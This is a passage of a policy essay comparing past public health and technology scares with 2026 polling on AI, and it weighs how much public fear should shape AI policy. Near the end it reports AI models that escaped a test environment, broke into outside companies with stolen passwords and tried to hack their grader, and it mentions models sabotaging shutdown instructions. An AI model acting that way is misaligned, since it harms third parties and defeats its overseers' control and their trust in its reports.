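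Researchers also disagree about particular cases. The review of Mazur's book calls the cranberry scare a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner leave it undecided. They class the breast cancer risk from hormone replacement therapy as real, but *Health Scares*, a survey of the research on public alarms, counts the therapy as a scare. That survey defines a health scare by the gap between perceived and actual risk, so every alarm that fits the definition is exaggerated, and a collection of them can't show how often alarms in general are exaggerated.

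Even if everyone agreed on all 88 verdicts, they wouldn't give an overall rate of false alarms, because Hansen and Tickner studied only cases that somebody had already accused of being false. Suppose regulators took 1,000 precautionary actions over the period and critics complained about 88, including the four judged false. If critics notice every false alarm, the rate is 4 in 1,000. If they notice only one in ten, it is 40 in 1,000. Critics have good reason to look for the worst examples, so finding only four is some evidence that clear false alarms are rare. But critics can easily miss a product that nobody developed because a rule forbade it.

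Hansen and Tickner's claim that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings has a similar weakness. The European Environment Agency's first collection of cases contained only missed warnings. Its editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received no suitable ones, but companies had little reason to help with a book about the value of precaution. Comparing those cases with a filtered list of alleged false alarms reveals more about how people compiled the lists than about how often each mistake happens.

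### The cases that the lists leave out

Maas's list of technologies that societies held back from has the same gap, because he didn't sort the wise decisions from the mistaken ones. A fair test would need alarms of all four kinds in this table.

| | The danger was real | The danger was absent or much smaller than feared |
|---|---|---|
| Many people had a vivid picture | Fallout, leaded petrol | Test-tube babies, irradiated food |
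| Few people had any picture | Asbestos, X-rays for tonsils | The return of the corn blight |

Famous controversies come almost entirely from the top row. Critics of regulation collect cases from the right-hand column, and the European Environment Agency's missed warnings come from the left-hand column. Nobody has drawn a sample from the whole table. In a favorable review of Mazur's book, the magazine Choice noted that no comparable study exists of warnings that people neither hyped nor heeded and that later proved true.

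**Leaded petrol.** In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stops engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after exposure to the additive, some after hallucinating and becoming violent. Newspapers called it "loony gas". New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the petrol, and its maker suspended sales in 1925.

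In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. A government committee then examined about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers, and found no clear poisoning from ordinary use. It reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban as long as companies followed safety rules. The committee also asked for longer studies, but the government left most of that research to the industry, and sales resumed.

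Henderson was right. Rich countries began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each.

The bans of 1924 were wise on the evidence of the time. Everyone knew that lead was poisonous, nobody had measured the effects of breathing small amounts for years, and cars ran without it. But the public had pictured workers going mad, and the larger harm was a slight loss of intelligence in millions of children. When the committee examined drivers and found them well, it addressed the newspapers' fear but not Henderson's. A vivid picture can weaken a correct warning because people relax once the dramatic version fails to happen.

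**Asbestos.** A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. In 1930 Edward Merewether and Charles Price published a study of 363 British asbestos workers. About a quarter had scarred lungs, as did about four fifths of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. The government brought in dust controls the next year, but only for certain factory processes. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that heavily exposed workers also had a much higher risk of lung cancer.

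Builders kept putting asbestos into ships, schools and houses into the 1970s. People thought of it mainly as protection against fire, which it was, and its victims fell ill decades after breathing the dust. Britain didn't ban all kinds of asbestos until 1999, and mesothelioma, a cancer nearly always caused by asbestos, still kills more than 2,000 people there each year. By the 1930s the evidence justified much stricter limits on dusty work, and by the 1960s it justified replacing asbestos wherever another material would do, but no large public movement demanded either.

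Medical X-rays caused even less alarm. Mazur recalls that in 1944 doctors shrank his infected tonsils with X-rays, a treatment they gave to thousands of children. Decades later, researchers found that it caused thyroid cancer. Parents saw it as an up-to-date treatment from a doctor they trusted, so the public's calm was poor evidence that it was safe.

**Test-tube babies.** People had a frightening picture of human conception outside the body more than 40 years before anyone achieved it. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a government that grows its citizens in bottles and designs them for different kinds of work. When the British researchers Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe tried to help infertile couples by fertilizing eggs in a dish, critics predicted deformed children and human breeding programs. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the research in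 1971. James Watson, who later decided that fears about gene splicing were overblown, told a congressional committee in 1974 that success would set off a political and moral uproar around the world.

In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth to a healthy daughter, Louise, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization. Within weeks a Gallup poll found that about 60 percent of Americans approved of the procedure. Doctors have since used it to help parents have more than 10 million children. The fear of deformed children was reasonable before the first birth, because researchers had produced healthy rabbits and mice but had little evidence from primates. Later studies found a somewhat higher rate of birth defects, though part of the increase seems to come from the parents' infertility. The prediction that a state program would select embryos was partly right, since parents can now choose among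 embryos in clinics. People who believe that an embryo has the same rights as a child still object, because their objection doesn't depend on whether the babies are healthy.

Refusing IVF would have been a mistake, but IVF had advantages that many other feared technologies lack. A single healthy baby was strong evidence against the worst prediction, and it arrived only nine months after the attempt. The couples who took the risk also wanted the benefit. Britain set up an inquiry in 1982 and passed a law in 1990 that licenses clinics and bars researchers from growing embryos for more than 14 days.

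The American government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilization long after the public's fear of it had faded. From the mid-1970s, federal rules allowed funding only if an ethics board had reviewed the research. The board reported in 1979 that such research could be acceptable, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and funded none of it. Private clinics developed the method with patients' fees, and for years they commonly transferred several embryos at once to improve the odds of pregnancy. As a result, many women had twins or triplets, who were much more likely to be born prematurely.

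## What the public pictures and wants on AI

Most people had to judge gene splicing, test-tube babies and the first reactors without any experience of them, but many have already used AI. In the summer of 2026, 59 percent of American adults had used it at least a few times in the past month, often as a chatbot, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). But the forms of AI that frighten people most, such as machines that could do nearly every job or escape human control, do not exist yet. The public therefore judges AI partly from experience and partly from a picture that is much older than chatbots.

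### A century of robots

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a factory makes artificial workers so cheaply that humans no longer need jobs. The workers then revolt and kill everyone except one man. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines designed to keep people from harm end up forbidding almost everything people enjoy. A military computer network starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator* (1984), and in *Her* (2013) a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system.

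*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts 300 works of fiction and nonfiction into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will help them live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will stop needing each other. They hope that AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them. A hope and its fear are often about the same machine, since one that can do all the work can also take every job. Soddy similarly pictured atomic energy as a force that would thaw the poles but could also blow up the earth.

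In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then tested these eight ideas on 1,078 people in Britain, a few years before ChatGPT appeared. Those who had heard of AI rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and also rated how likely it was to come true. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, and "excited" or "likely" means a score of 8 to 10.

| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
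|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Be better company than humans | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Give our military smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
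| Become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Only two of the four hopes excited more people than they worried. The perfect friend, which the researchers had meant as a pleasant idea, worried almost three times as many people as it excited. People were at least as concerned about being replaced as about being overpowered, so the robot uprising was only one of several fears.

It's harder to show that the fears came from films. When the researchers asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, which suggests some influence from fiction, but only 14 mentioned a film, series or other fiction. Someone can absorb an idea from *The Terminator* without naming it. The fear of extinction, at least, is older than the chatbots. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports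 a British Science Association survey in which 36 percent of the public thought that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival.

People can also have both a film and an ordinary worry in mind. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". But his main concern was losing his job, and he pictured a line of self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night.

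### What using AI does to the picture

Americans are using AI more, but their opinion of it has worsened. TechSpot reports that in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University survey of 1,397 adults, 27 percent had never used AI tools, down from 33 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55 percent, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

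Yet people who use AI a lot are more hopeful than people who don't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adult citizens in June and July 2026 how AI would affect the country over the next ten years. Among those who hadn't used it in the past month, 54 percent expected a negative effect, compared with 29 percent of those who used it many times or almost daily. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for party, age, education, income and other differences. Once they accounted for use, they found no such gap between people who had heard a lot about AI and people who had heard less.

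Both findings can be true. People who were already using AI may have become more worried, or the new users may include reluctant people whose employers or schools expect them to use it. The Annenberg survey also can't show whether using AI makes people hopeful or hopeful people use it more.

Experience informs people about some harms much better than others. Of the 13 areas in the survey, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to help (57 percent) than to hurt (16 percent). People were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and jobs, where they may already have seen problems. Years of harmless conversations with a chatbot are good evidence about chatbots but weak evidence about a system that could run a company or a weapons program. The first signs of trouble with control have come mostly from laboratories. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety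 Majority* (2026) notes that researchers there have documented advanced models sabotaging instructions to shut down. The institute conducts polls to inform AI policy, and its questions lean toward safety rules.

### Too fast, according to most Americans

In a poll of 2,140 adults taken between September 24 and 28, 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. According to Labow, 76 percent of Democrats said "too quickly", compared with 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

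Other pollsters got similar answers. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share saying "too quickly" at 63 percent, with 2 percent saying "too slowly", 19 percent "about the right pace" and 16 percent "not sure". An Economist/YouGov poll from May, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), put it at 71 percent. Comparing the February and September polls suggests that people who aren't sure tend to choose "about right" or "too slowly" when a poll reports no "not sure" answer. The share saying "too fast" barely differs between the two, so those answers probably aren't just guesses by people with no view.

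Quinnipiac's pollsters asked about the dangers more directly in a national poll of adults that they released on September 30, after warnings about rogue AI agents (programs that act on their own) had been in the news. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports these results:

- 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25 percent were not.
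- 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so.
- 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.
- 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The first answer is easy to overinterpret, because "somewhat concerned" covers anything from a passing thought to real fear, and almost half of the 73 percent chose it. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 percent could sensibly choose it. The second answer counts against the idea that the public is simply frightened of the robots in films, since most people worry more about other people.

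The pollsters also offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent of people wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, 47 percent wanted them to slow down, and the other 23 percent chose one of the remaining options or had no opinion. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

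### Slowing down or stopping

The share of Americans who want to stop AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the advocacy group that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, asked whether people supported an immediate pause. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, and asked them to choose between two policies at a time.

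| Poll | The proposal | The alternative | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Not supporting it | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% (against 17%) |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban | Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% (against 66%) |
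| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |

These figures are more consistent than they seem. If everyone who chose "stop" in the four-way question would also support a pause, along with about seven in ten of those who chose "slow down", total support would be 63 percent (30 plus 33), just under two-thirds. Many people seem to prefer strict rules to a ban, and a ban to no rules at all. Advocates and opponents of a pause can both cite these figures truthfully, because most Americans support a pause but most don't choose one when rules are also available.

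Answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the same June survey, 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, but only 21 percent preferred a similar ban on AI "more powerful than today's" to safety standards. "Smarter than humans" is a higher threshold, and people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, especially if nobody mentions a drawback.

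Reminding people of competition with China doesn't change their minds much, though. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey of registered voters in which eight in ten favored careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

The same voters didn't agree on who should regulate AI. In Labow's survey, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent favored the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Americans distrust the companies and want the government to restrain them, but in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

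### Preferences in other countries

The British public is about as cautious. Two-thirds of people in a 2026 survey by King's College London said the government should regulate AI companies closely even if that slows development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. The Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, found in a poll with Ipsos that 39 percent of adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 percent saw it as an opportunity.

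Most such questions let people ask for safety without giving up much. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) made the choice harder. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Varying these features made it possible to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

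People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often if it put safety first, or roughly 56 percent of the time against 44 percent. The other two features each mattered about a quarter as much, with people slightly preferring government and international control. Twelve points is a clear preference, but a much milder one than the 86 percent support for safety standards suggests. (It also understates how people chose when safety and innovation were directly opposed. If the researchers set each proposal's features independently, half the pairs would have had the same goal on both sides, and safety would have won about 62 percent of the remaining pairs.)

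The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India. In China the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about the growth AI could bring. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones. This matters for any treaty because those two countries lead in AI.

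People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared most about safety, while left or right politics made no difference. People who knew more about AI were more in favor of regulating it, which is evidence against the view that only ignorance makes the public cautious. But respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs gave safety less priority than others. The two results are compatible, since a well-paid professional can want regulation and still expect to gain more from innovation than a truck driver does.

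### Refusing the data center

Few people have refused AI itself, but many have opposed the data centers that run it. These hold thousands of computers that need large amounts of electricity, and often water for cooling. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in a March 2026 survey that 71 percent of Americans opposed building one near them, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Opposition to a local nuclear power plant was lower, at 53 percent, and has never passed 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001.

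When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned resource use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent naming energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Most of the other reasons were concerns about AI itself. Supporters mostly expected jobs.

Opposition also rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in the summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, while people's views of AI in general stayed the same. Even among the heaviest users of AI, 60 percent were opposed. Opposition was highest, at 70 percent, among adults under 30, who usually welcome new technology.

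By the summer, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They went against the industry in 40, either by approving bans, moratoria and other limits or by rejecting proposals that favored construction (Williams, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, 2026). Voters worried about electricity bills and wanted local control (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026). Anger about pollution also played a part, and Black environmental organizers had been fighting such projects for years (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

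If about 60 percent of voters in every town opposed data centers, opponents could win 40 of 41 town votes, so the result doesn't require near unanimity. The towns also weren't a random sample, because measures usually reach the ballot where somebody already feels strongly.

Many of the complaints are about fairness. Texas exempts data centers from its sales tax, at a cost approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural people had noticed that the officials closing schools for lack of money were "also giving billions to data centers". Juma blamed this kind of unfairness for resistance to new technology. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

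Most votes against data centers are not votes against AI, judging by the reasons people give and by the fact that heavy AI users, who don't want to lose their chatbots, also oppose data centers. But in the June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 57 percent of voters preferred a ban on local data centers to data centers with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and job-protection rules. Those rules wouldn't save any water or electricity, so about a fifth of the voters seem to have been objecting partly to uncontrolled AI. They may have had no other way to object, since town councils have no say over what AI companies train.

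A town that refuses a data center also loses little access to AI. A town in Ohio can ban data centers and keep using chatbots that run in Virginia. The developer can build elsewhere, just as companies once expected to move biotechnology laboratories abroad, but not if enough places refuse.

### How settled these opinions are

The wording of a question can make the same public look hostile or friendly. In the spring of 2026, three pollsters asked Americans about a data center in their area. Gallup found 71 percent opposed, Quinnipiac found 65 percent, according to Texas Scorecard (2026), and Annenberg found 49 percent. The Annenberg question let people say they neither supported nor opposed it, and a quarter chose that answer in the summer. Many of them probably lean against a data center, but not firmly.

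Answers to general questions about AI vary even more. In April 2026, 53 percent of people had a favorable impression of AI and 40 percent an unfavorable one, according to Echelon Insights (2026). Two months later, 56 percent of voters told the AI Policy Institute that they were more concerned than excited. The same person can give both answers, because many people expect both benefits and harms. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person and 35 percent that it would make life worse, yet 70 percent expected harmful unintended outcomes.

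The polls disagree about which generation is more worried. Fortune reports that adults under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than those over 60, but the AI Policy Institute found that 41 percent of voters under 35 were concerned, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. Different sampling may explain some of the difference, since the September poll used a panel recruited by random sampling and the AI Policy Institute used people who had signed up for online surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) found that only 18 percent of 112 studies of AI opinion used random samples, and 43 percent used online samples with no adjustment to match the population. It also warns that support for a use of AI doesn't reliably predict whether people will use it themselves.

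People who know little about AI can change their minds quickly. At a Harvard book talk on whether AI could destroy humanity, the audience's median estimate of that risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent during a talk and a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the people least familiar with the subject moved the most. The paper treats the change as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, because those whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. That's plausible, but a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern even with unsound arguments. People who attend such talks also aren't typical, as their starting estimate of 50 percent shows.

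The national averages have been steadier. In March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53 percent did in September, despite a summer of alarming news and a public call from AI company leaders for a slowdown. In every poll here, between 60 and 71 percent said AI is moving too fast.

But most people don't treat AI as an urgent political issue. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, notes that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their top issues. That is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

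People may simply not care, but other explanations are probably better. Some may say "likely" to a pollster without believing it the way they believe their rent will go up. Others may feel that they can't do anything about it. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, 62 percent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one respondent asked, "Who is going to ask me?" Theusch, the truck driver, said much the same. Jain draws a comparison with abortion in the United States, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. On this view, a crisis could quickly make AI a leading issue, while data centers are one already because people can see where they will be built.

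## How much weight public opinion should have in AI policy

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump has still rejected a slowdown. Both his supporters and his critics cite the history of earlier technologies.

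### The argument for discounting public opinion

People who would give the public's fear of AI little weight argue roughly as follows:

1. Vivid fear made publics refuse nuclear power and modified crops.
2. Those refusals did more harm than good.
3. The public's fear of AI is the same kind of fear.
4. So governments should give it little weight.

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) complains in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that the myth of Prometheus haunts people in updated forms such as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator, and he blames caution for the reactors that nobody built. He says any slowing of AI will cost lives, and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The economic policy writer James Pethokoukis treats opposition to AI, data centers and nuclear power as one movement in *The axis of US decline*, published in Faster, Please. He calls ordinary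 people's worries about electricity, water, jobs and extinction "mostly unfounded", and imagines how rich and clean America might be if it had built the thousand reactors that officials once planned for the year 2000.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he argues that fear of AI is the latest in a series of mistaken panics. In his view, the threat of nuclear war, the only real one of this kind, taught people to expect science to end in catastrophe, and exaggerated fear now leads to bad laws.

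The history supports the first two premises only in part. Falling demand and expensive borrowing caused much of the decline in American reactor orders, and many Europeans rejected genetically modified food because it offered them nothing they wanted. Germany's early reactor closures and the Philippine order against Golden Rice look like mistakes. But rejecting the supersonic airliner and pausing gene splicing in 1974 were wise, and anyone who cites only reactors and crops leaves out these cases. Slow Boring, an American policy newsletter, agrees that anti-nuclear activists did harm in the 1970s but objects to techno-optimists' sweeping claims about technology in general.

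The economist John Quiggin (2023) replied to Andreessen that solar power is the better example of technological success, since the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of it a year, almost as much as the total capacity of all nuclear plants. His argument is relevant to refusing reactors today, but not to refusing them in the 1970s, when solar panels were far too expensive to replace a power station.

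A different problem with Lewis's list is that it includes only warnings he thinks failed. In Mazur's collection of health warnings, 18 of 31 proved valid. One of Lewis's examples also works against him. He mentions a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and replies that covid killed 7 million in three years. But that is roughly the number of deaths governments reported. The World Health Organization estimates that almost 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. The pundit was much closer to the truth than anyone who expected no pandemic.

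### Is the fear of AI like the fear of reactors?

The two fears have similar origins, since fiction supplied the early pictures of both technologies. But the comparison would justify ignoring the public only if the evidence behind the fear of AI were also weak and refusing AI would do similar harm.

In the 1970s, American reactor safety officials told the public that a major accident would probably never happen. Many of the people who build AI, by contrast, are worried themselves. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division among the signers. The signers warned that AI systems may soon design their own successors faster than people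 can understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing this down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signers agree on less than one might assume from their number. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he expects a planned approach to go better than a panicked response to a crisis. Signing the statement also required less than signing Paul Berg's letter in 1974, when the biologists gave up some of their own experiments.

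Company leaders then went further. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Gardels (2026) reports in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, at least in principle.

#### What has already gone wrong

The worry also rests on incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They found an unknown security flaw, reached the internet and used stolen passwords, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they broke into at least one other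 company, Modal Labs. Anthropic and Meta have since admitted that their systems intruded on outsiders' computers.

Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. He is worried because the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

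These incidents partly support the public's picture. People learned from films that a machine might escape its makers' control while pursuing a goal, and a small version of this has now happened. But those who expect hatred from a machine are probably wrong about the motive, since OpenAI's models were trying to pass a test, not to rule or kill as machines do in films. The incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably contain their systems, but much weaker evidence about how much damage a stronger system would do. Amodei's date for a takeover of the internet is still a forecast.

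Other fears of AI have less support. The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* argues that opposition to data centers rests mostly on misinformation, and notes that Loudoun County, Virginia, which had more of them than anywhere else before the AI boom, is one of the richest counties in the country. That is fair evidence that data centers don't ruin the places around them, though it doesn't show who will pay for the extra power lines. A government can reasonably give more weight to the fear of losing control of AI than to the fear of data centers.

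#### Do the insiders have something to sell?

Some people think AI companies frighten the public on purpose. Lewis writes that companies have learned to use people's appetite for apocalypse to get attention. The business site Quartz said that an earlier essay by Amodei about how dangerous AI could become also reads as a "positioning statement". Such warnings can benefit a company because they make its product sound powerful and because strict rules may be harder on smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favor it. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published his second essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

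But a company that calls its own product dangerous also invites regulation and lawsuits, which most companies try to avoid. Andreessen has an interest too, since his firm invests in technology companies that could lose money if governments slow AI down. Motives don't settle much here, so it's better to look at evidence outsiders can check. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests, so OpenAI can't have invented the incident for publicity.

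Amodei also says that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well a model does what its developers intend). A delay that long in a close race is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic about the reason.

#### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. They cover the first years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and national safety rules. Most of the lessons come from weapons and treaties. Researchers who discuss power stations tend to treat nuclear safety rules as a model to adapt, while Andreessen treats them as a disaster.

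The sample is slanted because Hatz included only works that make recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. Someone who thinks governments should leave AI alone would seldom write one. Even so, the review shows that people can draw opposite lessons from the same history. Hatz also repeats warnings from the literature that nuclear technology is only one case and that nobody can rerun the twentieth century to see what a different policy would have done.

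The differences between AI and nuclear technology matter as much as the similarities. Hatz lists AI's speed, the leading role of private companies, and the difficulty of inspecting software. Makrehchi (*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, 2025) adds that a nuclear program needs rare materials and complex plants, while anyone can cheaply copy an AI model once its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) are public. It is therefore harder to enforce a refusal of AI than a refusal of reactors, but it is also harder to undo the release of a dangerous model.

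| | Nuclear power, mid-1970s | Gene splicing, 1974 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' view | Mostly reassuring | Many worried | Many worried, with disagreement about remedies |
| Harm so far | A serious fire, but no known deaths among the public | None | Break-ins at outside companies, with little damage |
| Could a country protect itself by refusing alone? | Mostly, though fallout crosses borders | Partly | Partly at best, since systems built abroad could reach it |
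| Main loss from refusing | Electricity without coal smoke | A few months of some experiments | Uncertain, perhaps cures for major diseases |

The fear of losing control of AI therefore resembles the biologists' fear in 1974 more than the public's fear of reactors. This means a government can't dismiss the fear just because people were wrong about reactors, but it doesn't show that the fear is correct, since the hazard the biologists feared turned out to be negligible. AI also differs from gene splicing because refusing it for long could mean losing far more than a few months of experiments.

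### What a slowdown might cost

Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, delay will kill people, as Andreessen says.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths. Delaying it by one year would then cost about 6 million lives. But about 8 billion people are alive, so if the delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by just 0.075 percentage points, it would save as many lives on average as it cost. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the break-even point would still be under 0.4 percentage points. (This counts the death of an 85-year-old and the death of a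 child as equal, which if anything favors speed.)

The argument from lost cures is decisive only if a delay would hardly make AI safer. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study misbehavior in current models. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. But if researchers would learn nothing useful during a delay, or less careful developers would simply catch up, millions of people would die because of the delay and AI would be no safer.

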